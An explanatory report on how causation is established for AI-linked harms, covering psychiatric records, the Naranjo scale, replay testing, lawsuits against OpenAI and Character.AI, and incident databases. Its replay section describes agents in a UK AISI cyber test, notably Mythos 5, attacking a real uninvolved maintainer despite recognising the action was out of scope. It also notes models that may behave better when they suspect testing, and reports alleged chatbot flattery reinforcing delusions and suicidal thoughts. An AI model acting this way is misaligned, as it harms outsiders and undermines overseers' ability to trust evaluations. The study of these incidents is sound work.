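The chatbot is easier to connect with a narrower harm, his initial refusal of olanzapine. He told staff that its advice had influenced his decision, and the transcript contains that advice. This evidence is not conclusive, because he may have been reluctant to take the drug whatever the chatbot wrote. He accepted it on admission to the psychiatric ward but refused it again weeks later in a private unit, after his carers had restricted his use of the chatbot.

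### Looking for more cases

Investigators can find similar cases by searching medical records. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched clinical notes from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", then read the matching notes for signs of harm. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, and chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 of them. Worsening delusions were the most common problem, and others included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Some other patients used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

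The Danish figure of 38 cases among 54,000 people, or 0.07 per cent, is not a rate of harm among chatbot users. A case counted only if the patient mentioned the chatbot, a clinician wrote it down, and the note contained one of the search words. A note that a patient "talks to an AI all night" would not have matched. The 54,000 also include people who never used a chatbot. OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania is also 0.07 per cent, but the match is a coincidence.

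These gaps could greatly change the answer. If a fifth of the patients used chatbots and the search found only one in five of those harmed, the rate among users would be 190 in 10,800, or about 1.8 per cent, which is 25 times as high. But the researchers judged only that the notes of the 38 patients were compatible with harm, so some of them may have deteriorated for other reasons. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in such notes over time to staff becoming more aware of chatbots, although he also expects that many cases remain undetected.

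*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with complete data on severity, whereas delusions were the most common problem in the Danish records. A reader who knew only the news coverage would therefore have a distorted idea of which harms are typical.

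These are counts of articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered can be counted ten times. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. The difference could mean that chatbots are more dangerous for minors, or that newspapers are more likely to cover a minor's death than a minor's recovery.

Chung and colleagues did not try to verify the events, and they warn that media reports cannot establish causality. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, while only one drew on police or medical documents. So reporters often had evidence of what the chatbot wrote but little independent evidence about the person's health, which an investigator would need to rule out other causes. The articles are still useful for finding cases to investigate.

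### The Naranjo scale

Drug regulators have long had to judge large numbers of unverified single cases. The US Food and Drug Administration received more than two million reports of suspected side effects in 2025 (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*). The Naranjo scale is a widely used method for assessing such reports, in which an assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points. A total of 0 or less means the drug is a "doubtful" cause, 1 to 4 means "possible", 5 to 8 "probable", and 9 or more "definite".

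The table gives the questions and an illustrative scoring of the London case, with ChatGPT in place of the drug. Shah and Morrin did not score the case themselves. An unknown answer scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No | ChatGPT in the London case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier conclusive reports link the drug to this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0: earlier reports are not conclusive |
| 2. Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Unclear |
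| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped or received an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1: he improved after the restriction |
| 4. Did it return when the patient restarted? | +2 | −1 | 0: not tested |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | −1: drugs and sleep loss |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0: not tested |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic concentration of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0: no equivalent |
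| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0: unknown |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0: no known episode |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0: psychiatric symptoms |

The verdict depends on when exposure to the chatbot began. The patient had used AI at home and at work for several years. If that use counts as exposure, it came before the illness, which gives 2 points for timing and a total of 2, or "possible". But the intense conversations began after he took the drugs, and his preoccupation with the chatbot may itself have been a symptom. The total is 0 if the timing is treated as unknown and −1 if the illness came first, and both scores count as "doubtful".

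The recreational drugs don't score much better. They gain one point for earlier evidence, two for timing and one for improvement, and lose one because sleep loss and stress are other possible causes. Their total of 3 also falls in the "possible" range, although Shah and Morrin consider them the more likely cause. The scale is too coarse to rank several causes that acted in the same week.

The timing question also applies well to chatbots, and the evidence can be better than it usually is for drugs. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026), experts scored 723 American drug reports and gave 0 for timing in 99 per cent of cases because treatment dates were missing. A full chat log has a date and time for every message. The onset of illness is harder to date, although changes in the user's messages may help.

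The question about other causes also applies to harms from AI systems, and it is often the most important one. Answering it requires judgement as well as data. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the experts scored this question differently in 186 of the 723 reports, with disagreements in both directions.

Stopping and restarting chatbot use is less informative. Doctors who take a chatbot away from a psychotic patient will nearly always treat the patient at the same time. Restoring a suspected cause of psychosis to see whether the illness returns would be unethical, so investigators have to rely on patients who start using the chatbot again on their own. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises the case of a 26-year-old woman whose delusions returned when she continued to use a chatbot after stopping her medication.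 Stopping the medication could explain her relapse at least as well as the chatbot does.

Hours of use are an unreliable substitute for dose. Mania keeps people awake and talkative, so heavy use can be a result of the illness. Unlike a pill, which contains the same chemical whatever the patient believes, a chatbot gives replies that depend on what the user types, so a delusional user may receive more delusional replies.

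The placebo and concentration questions mostly don't work for chatbots, since there is no inert chatbot that a user would mistake for the real one, and a blood test can't measure how much flattery a user received. The last question, which asks about objective evidence, is also a poor fit. Lopez and colleagues' system classes psychiatric disorders as subjective symptoms, so a chatbot case involving one earns no point here even when several doctors have examined the patient.

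The Naranjo scale works better when a chatbot's advice leads to a physical exposure. Abesadze and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who developed paranoia and hallucinations after taking sodium bromide as a salt substitute, following misinformation from a chatbot. A blood test can confirm bromide poisoning, and investigators can then use the Naranjo questions to link the bromide to his symptoms. To determine whether he took it because of the chatbot, they would also need the conversation and his own account.

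### Replay as a causal test

Investigators can sometimes rerun an AI system from a recorded point just before a harmful act. They let the system continue from that point many times, then change one factor and run it many times again. If everything else stays the same, the difference in how often the act occurs estimates the effect of that factor in that situation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, used this method after an incident in its own research. In July 2026 it was testing AI agents on cybersecurity exercises, with internet access and without some of the developers' safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted a public software project whose maintainer was not involved in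 the exercise. A human reviewer blocked the attempt, and AISI found no resulting harm, so the event was a near miss.

AISI first listed contributing causes: the exercise was hard, the agents had internet access, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise appear impossible within its limits. The prompt could not be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still went outside those limits.

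Another possible cause was that Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated characters. It had described its targets that way, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. During long tasks, an agent's earlier work is periodically condensed into a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the key act and added facts that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real.

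They ran the model 25 times with no added facts and 25 times with each of eight larger numbers of facts, up to 16. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's commands, so the reruns could not affect anyone. A run counted as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action.

Mythos 5 continued in every run, even with all 16 facts in the summary. But when the researchers paused the task and asked about the plan, the model needed only about four facts to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So a lack of information about the target does not explain the behaviour in the replay. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, but they acknowledge that their evidence for how training might have produced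 this is indirect.

An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued attacking in only 3 of 25 replay runs, about 88 per cent fewer than would have continued without the instruction. With so few runs, the true rate of continued attacks under the instruction could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

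The researchers also changed the model while keeping the situation fixed. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued the attack. The fault may therefore lie in the older model, but Opus 5.5 also seemed more aware that its conduct might be under test, and it may have behaved well for that reason. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of their main replay analysis because it so often recognised the simulation.

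A replay rate estimates how often a model would act once it had reached the point where the replay starts, not how often the incident occurs in ordinary use or even in the original test. The reruns started when Mythos 5 was already about to act, a point most runs never reached. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions by the model in 9 of the 43 original runs.

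Järviniemi and colleagues also replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral language in every condition. This made the summary more accurate, but it meant that even the version with no added facts differed from what the model had seen in July. The model still attacked without those words, so they were not necessary for the behaviour.

Investigators could apply the same method to a chatbot conversation. They could give the model the London patient's transcript up to his question about mania, generate 100 replies, and count how many told him he was well. They could then remove the earlier messages about spiritual awakening, or substitute another model, and count again. This would help show whether the model or the preceding conversation produced the reassurance. It would not show how the patient would have reacted to a different answer.

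The patient tried a simpler version himself by putting the same prompt into a different language model, and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor or other healthcare professional. But a model's wording is partly random, so one reply doesn't reliably show how either system usually answers. As with the rival chatbot in Brooks's case, the second model may not have had the earlier conversation.

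A proper replay would need the chats that Shah and Morrin never saw, any stored memories and hidden instructions, and the same version of ChatGPT-4o. If OpenAI has altered or retired that version, outsiders can test only its successors, and a cautious answer from a newer model does not show how the old one would usually have replied.

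## Proving causation in court

A court can order an AI company to hand over models and records that outside investigators could not otherwise obtain. Before an American trial, the two sides exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. Each side must produce relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. At trial, lawyers cross-examine those witnesses, including scientific experts. A judge or jury then decides whether the claim is more likely true than not, which is the usual standard of proof in civil cases.

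Allan Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI is going through this process alongside many others. In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers in his case and six others said they expected to question at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to collect terabytes of records, to prepare eight cases for trial.

### But-for causes and substantial factors

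Under the *but-for test*, a defendant's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for that conduct. This test uses the same counterfactual comparison and has the same problem with backup causes. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire counts as a cause under the test.

California uses a *substantial factor* test. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), in which a 12-year-old boy drowned on a lake trip with a friend's family. Jurors found the friend's parents negligent but decided their negligence was not the "proximate cause" of his death. The state's supreme court objected that the word "proximate" could lead jurors to pick whatever came just before the harm. In a chatbot case, that would often be the user's own last act.

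The state's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as something a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. The instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so claimants must still pass the but-for test, except in cases like the two fires. Showing that the defendant took away a small chance of a better outcome is not enough. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), an appeal court would not hold a doctor liable for missing a cancer at a stage when the patient would probably have died anyway.

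The law also narrows the choice of comparator. Someone who sues over a defective product has to connect the harm to the defect, so the comparator for Brooks is a ChatGPT without the alleged defects. If a less flattering version would have left him just as deluded, his defect claim should fail, even if he would have been fine without a chatbot.

Foreseeability and intervening causes also limit how far responsibility extends. Harm is *foreseeable* if a reasonable company would have anticipated that general kind of harm, even if not the exact events. An *intervening cause* is an act, often a person's own decision, that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. It can relieve the defendant of liability, particularly if nobody could have foreseen it. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, with exceptions, so the chatbot cases depend heavily on what the company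 knew about users in crisis.

The intervening act can also be someone else's. Fortune (2025) reports a suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. In separate suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, victims and their families allege that OpenAI's public relations officials overrode a recommendation from its safety team to refer the attacker's account to the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this account. Internal emails could settle who is right about the recommendation, but the families would still need to show that a referral would probably have prevented the shooting.

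### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

In February 2026 a judge ordered twelve California lawsuits, including Brooks's, to proceed together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage shared evidence and legal arguments, but each claimant must still prove specific causation.

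The first eight cases all concern harms in or after April 2025 that the claimants link to GPT-4o. Their lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence through flattery, humanlike mannerisms, a lasting memory of personal details and constant encouragement to keep talking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cautions that the petition is partisan, and the complaints are too.

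The fullest public dispute over causation concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm conversations in May 2024 and again in February 2025. After the second change, they say, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

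The timing is consistent with their claim, but also with a worsening illness that made him both more suicidal and more reliant on the chatbot. If the tenfold increase is in the number of messages, it roughly matches the growth in his overall use, so the share of messages about self-harm may hardly have changed.

When Adam's family sued OpenAI, they said that he had mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT had mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm (Fortune, 2025). The flags would be good evidence that OpenAI could have known he was in danger. The 1,275 mentions are harder to interpret, because they would include any reply urging him to call a suicide helpline.

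OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argues that a full reading of the chats shows this, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cites his statements to the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In a filing that Futurism quotes, OpenAI argues as an alternative defense that Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product at least partly caused the harm.

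His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have died without ChatGPT, but they are not a complete defence. Under a long-standing rule, someone who wrongfully injures an unusually vulnerable person is responsible for the whole injury, even if a sturdier person would have escaped it. The count of 100 referrals and the family's count of 1,275 mentions both leave out what the chatbot wrote in between, so jurors would need to read the conversations in order. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complains that the family quoted selectively and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

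Lawyers for Joe Ceccanti's widow say he was among ChatGPT's earliest users and had no problems at first, but developed delusions after GPT-4o arrived (Tech Justice Law, *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*). This before-and-after comparison rules out some lifelong causes, but not other changes in his life around the same time.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026 after conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy, which his family says it steered towards suffering and death. The family's lawyers allege in a press release that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law, 2026). If so, the most obvious other explanations for his death are weaker than in Adam's case, although he may have had depression that nobody noticed.

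The ChatGPT product liability litigation is at an early stage, and no jury has yet ruled on causation. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the claimants' lawyers in August. In December the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service. If the court agreed, the families could not use strict product liability, which doesn't require them to prove carelessness. They could still sue for negligence, and they would have to prove causation under either theory.

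Proving a design defect may be difficult. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no specific line of code produces a given chatbot reply, so lawyers cannot identify a faulty part as they could with a car's brakes. They could instead ask experts with access to the old model to replay the conversations with a proposed safeguard added and see whether the replies improve.

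### Settlements with Character.AI

Megan Garcia brought the first American wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling addressed whether they would amount to a valid claim. The case never reached a jury because Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several others.

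These settlements don't show whether the chatbots caused the deaths. If both sides expect a 30 per cent chance of a $10 million verdict, the claim is worth about $3 million before legal costs, and both may prefer a payment near that figure to the risk of a trial. A company might also pay to keep internal documents out of open court. American courts generally don't allow a settlement as proof that the claim was valid, partly because people would otherwise be reluctant to settle.

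### The social media verdicts

Lawyers suing over chatbots have borrowed much of their approach from cases against social media companies, two of which reached verdicts in March 2026. The California verdict came from a group of test cases. Atkins reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (2025) that a judge had let these cases go to trial, rejecting the companies' argument that they were shielded by Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

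In the first trial, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. claimed that using YouTube and Instagram from childhood had damaged her mental health. The jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who studies addiction, testified for her that such platforms can be addictive. Meta, which owns Instagram, blamed conflict at home and other difficulties, which it argued had begun before she used the app. The jury found both companies liable and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. These percentages set each company's share of the damages, but nobody had measured how much each app contributed to her illness.

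The New Mexico case required proof that Meta had violated a consumer protection law, not that Instagram had made any particular child ill. The state's attorney general sued the company, accusing it of misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms, and the jury ordered it to pay $375 million in penalties for the violations.

Thousands of similar claims were pending in federal court in May, when Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reported that the first federal trial would start on 15 June. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, chiefly over allegedly false claims about safety. Florida had sued it in June. These suits resemble New Mexico's, and the states could win by proving deception, without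 proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

K.G.M.'s case is the closer precedent for injury cases like Brooks's. She persuaded a jury that a product's design could be a substantial factor in psychological harm despite other causes in her life, and the chatbot claimants will make the same argument under the same California test. They have better evidence in one respect, because a chat log records exactly what the product wrote to the person. Section 230 may also be less of an obstacle, since a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model rather than from other users.

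The scientific evidence about social media is harder to apply to chatbots. Studies of teenagers' Instagram use cannot establish general causation for delusions reinforced by a chatbot, and research on chatbots is newer and relies heavily on psychiatric case reports. Many of the ChatGPT cases also involve a suicide or a killing, which makes intervening causes a bigger problem than they were in K.G.M.'s case, where the harm was a continuing illness.

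### Discrimination across thousands of decisions

Some harms are easier to prove for a group than for any one of its members. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. He argues in *Mobley v. Workday* that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

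The age claim alleges *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Claimants have to identify the practice and show, usually with statistics, that it causes a significant disparity. The defendant can then argue that the practice relies on a reasonable factor other than age.

Suppose that a tool screens 10,000 younger and 10,000 older applicants with equal qualifications, and passes 20 per cent of the younger group but 15 per cent of the older one. At the younger group's rate, 500 more older applicants would have passed. With numbers this large, chance is not a plausible explanation. But the tool rejected 8,500 older applicants. If it never favoured anyone for being older, only 500 of them, about 6 per cent, were rejected because of their age, and nobody could tell which 500. If each applicant had to prove that they would probably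 have got an interview without the bias, all 8,500 could lose, although the tool had certainly harmed some of them.

The hard part of that example is showing that the applicants were equally qualified. Older applicants may apply for different jobs or have different experience, and the two sides' experts will probably disagree about which differences to adjust for. Workday also supplies software to many employers, which can configure it differently and make their own hiring decisions. A disparity across all of them might come from the employers' choices rather than from a common fault in the software. Researchers can test hiring systems from outside, but the applications and scores are in company records, which litigants can obtain through discovery.

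### Legal and scientific proof

A court has to decide the case before it, whereas a scientist who finds the evidence inconclusive can leave the question open and collect more data. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the claimant loses because they have not proved causation. This does not mean the court found the product harmless.

The standard of proof also produces predictable errors. Suppose that 100 claimants each show a 60 per cent probability that a chatbot caused their injury. All 100 should win, although about 40 would have been injured anyway. If the probability were 40 per cent for each, all 100 should lose, including about 40 whom the chatbot had harmed. An epidemiologist could use the same evidence to estimate that the chatbot caused 60 of the injuries in the first case and 40 in the second, with a margin of error, and would not have to say which ones.

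Juries can also disagree about the same science. If Brooks won, the verdict would settle what OpenAI owed him, but a jury in the next case could hear the same experts and find for the company. The evidence may be useful to researchers for longer than the verdicts, if the courts make the transcripts, internal tests and testimony public.

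## Public databases of AI incidents

Most suspected AI harms never reach court. Public databases cover many more of them than courts do, but their editors cannot make anyone hand over records, so they rely on news stories, court filings, company statements and other public documents.

### From a news story to an entry

In August 2026 Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported on Rebecca Green, who had let an AI "scribe" transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The scribe falsely added that she was taking illegal drugs. By mid-September the AI Incident Database listed her story on its welcome page as Incident 1695.

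Anyone can submit a story through a web form, which asks for the source's address, author, dates and full text. An editor then applies the five-question test from Atherton and McGregor's guide. Is there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did the AI help to produce the event? Did it cause harm or a credible near miss? Is the evidence adequate?

For Green's story, the question about harm is the hardest to answer. The guide normally excludes a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on, and an invented legal citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft. An invented citation becomes an incident once a lawyer files it in court. A false drug claim in a medical record resembles the filed citation, because other doctors may act on it. The evidence requirement is easier to meet, since one source is enough if it clearly supports the date, system, mechanism and harm.

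Editors treat each document as a report and each event as an incident. If Green sued, or a regulator investigated the scribe, editors would attach any document about it to Incident 1695. If the same scribe falsely recorded drug use for another patient, they could add a "variant", a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Editors also write a short description, mark unproven claims with words such as "reportedly", and tag the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use) and the people harmed.

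The AI Incident Database grew by about 350 incidents a year between the summer of 2024 and March 2025, and by nearly 500 a year from then until September 2026. It held just over 750 incidents in the summer of 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), and 962 by March 2025. Its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026.

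Those figures show when editors added the incidents, which can be long after the harm. In September 2026 they added a case that a Kansas television station had reported in October 2022. Our World in Data charts the database's yearly counts in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* and warns that the numbers for past years keep changing. A chart by year will usually undercount incidents in the most recent years.

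### Automated collection

The OECD's monitor relies mostly on language models to identify and classify AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service first processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

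Another model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write a summary and fill in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. The system then finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and the model checks whether any describes the same event. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 and 30, which would mean 3,650 or 11,000 a year.

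The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. If a regulator ruled on Green's case next year, the monitor might record a second event, while the AI Incident Database would still have one incident. The OECD also replaced its older machine-learning method in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries, so a jump in recorded events around that date could come from the change of method.

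The models can also fail to distinguish allegations from facts. The OECD monitor classifies a lawsuit over Google's Gemini in schools as an incident, with an AI-generated rationale that cites "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)".

A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, relies on public submissions and human editors, as the AI Incident Database does. Its data link harms to the groups affected, and *AI Harmonics* (2025) used them to study how severe harms were for different groups. The repository often dates an incident only to the month or year.

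*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three collections as they stood in early September 2026. Removing hazards and merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The two human-edited collections supplied 2,872 of these, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. The AI Incident Database's numbering had not passed 1,700, so AIAAIC must have contributed more than 1,100 incidents that the AI Incident Database lacked. The total may still include duplicates, because the researchers told their model to keep records separate when unsure, to avoid losing incidents through wrong mergers.

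### Coding harm, severity and cause

An entry becomes more useful for research once someone has assigned it to standard categories. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database. Its *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels of severity from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten come from CSET's earlier framework, and the three new ones are psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which concerns what people know and believe. Cases like that of Allan Brooks, whose alleged injuries are largely psychological, now fit a specific category.

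One incident can count in several categories, so the category totals add up to more than the number of incidents. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The severity levels only rank harms. A level-four harm is worse than a level-two harm but not necessarily twice as bad, so average severity scores can mislead. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an export of the tracker's data with 1,498 incidents and separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Malicious use was the largest risk group, with 567 incidents, followed by system failures and limitations, with 314.

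Causes are harder to classify than harms, because news stories rarely explain how a system works. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes a method for inferring them. An annotator first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer what technology the system probably used, and finally infers the likely technical causes of the failure. The annotator marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if it is only likely, and records the supporting passage and reasoning.

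In the first 41 incidents, 48.68 per cent of the labels were known and the rest were potential. This figure probably overstates how much outsiders know about causes, because it includes labels for goals, which are easier to assign. Each incident had an average of 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for technologies and 3.78 for causes. If all the goal labels were known, only about two in five of the others were. Using earlier incidents as a guide is also risky, because a wrong guess about one translation system can make the same guess seem more plausible for the next.

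The method does not suit every incident. Paeth and colleagues point out that some harms involve no technical failure. For example, a deepfake generator works as designed when it produces a convincing fake for a fraudster.

### Whether coders agree

Researchers test the consistency of coding by having two people, or a person and a model, label the same incidents separately. Raw agreement can overstate consistency because coders agree on some labels by chance. If two coders each mark 10 of 100 incidents as involving injury, they would agree on about 82 by chance, because both choose "no injury" so often. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond chance, as a share of the most they could. If they agree on 90 incidents, kappa is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, a value above 0.80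 by convention supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones.

The table compares results from three studies. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, had people code incidents involving children. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tested whether people and a model agreed on which incidents matched a topic. Allmendinger and colleagues used a model to code types of risk, the people harmed and the companies involved.

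| Study | What was coded | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | 0.73 (alpha) | – |
| Jiao and colleagues | Main cause of failure | 0.67 (alpha) | – |
| *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* | Injuries from autonomous vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* | Chatbot incidents | 0.68 | 0.81 |
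| Allmendinger and colleagues | Several labels together | – | 0.92 |

Models seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, though the samples are small. Each figure for vehicles and chatbots is an average over only three to six pairs of coders, and one perfect score may be due to a coder having seen the model's labels. The 0.92 is based on 100 incidents and one human coder. The MIT tracker's developers also report that their model matches expert consensus about as well as two experts match each other, but they have not yet published the details.

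Good results on one set of categories may not carry over to another. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model that identified the work tasks involved in each incident agreed substantially with people but fell short of the researchers' reference level. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used models to sort incidents into categories of security risk. The only human reviewer, labelling without seeing the models' answers, disagreed with their consensus 75 per cent of the time and finally overruled it on 553 of 1,200 incidents. The paper attributes the disagreement to ambiguous categories, but with one reviewer it could not test whether a second person would have agreed with the models.

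Agreement among coders also doesn't show that the original reports were right. Everyone who codes Green's case works from the same news story, so if the reporter made an error, they would all repeat it.

### Harm to children

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI had harmed someone under 18 or could credibly have done so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers coded each incident for harm to the individual, harm to the wider population and one main cause of failure, then resolved their disagreements.

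Harms to dignity and identity were the most common individual harms, with 475 incidents, of which 316 involved sexualised depictions. Psychological harms followed with 409 incidents, and physical harms with 85. The researchers attributed 779 incidents to the way people deployed or governed a system, 297 to misuse and 196 to technical failures of the model. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore misidentified a student's bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The coders recorded a reliability failure as the main cause, although Jiao and colleagues also blame the lack of a human check before the police response.

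The small share attributed to technical failures fits CSET's warning against blaming the model by default, but it is weak evidence of what causes harm to children. Coders agreed least about causes, and the researchers treat those findings as provisional. Journalists can also spot a school's poor use of a tool much more easily than a flaw in its model. Some of the codes go beyond the evidence in the cases. The study codes the suicide of Megan Garcia's son under overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design, although her lawsuit against Character.AI was settled without any finding on causation. Jiao and colleagues say their codes record associations rather than causes.

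The study also warns that its ranking of harms may be unreliable, because journalists and police are less likely to hear of a child gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot than of a fake nude image circulating in a school. It recorded 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use, but the true number relative to sexualised images could be far higher.

### Harms missing from company filings

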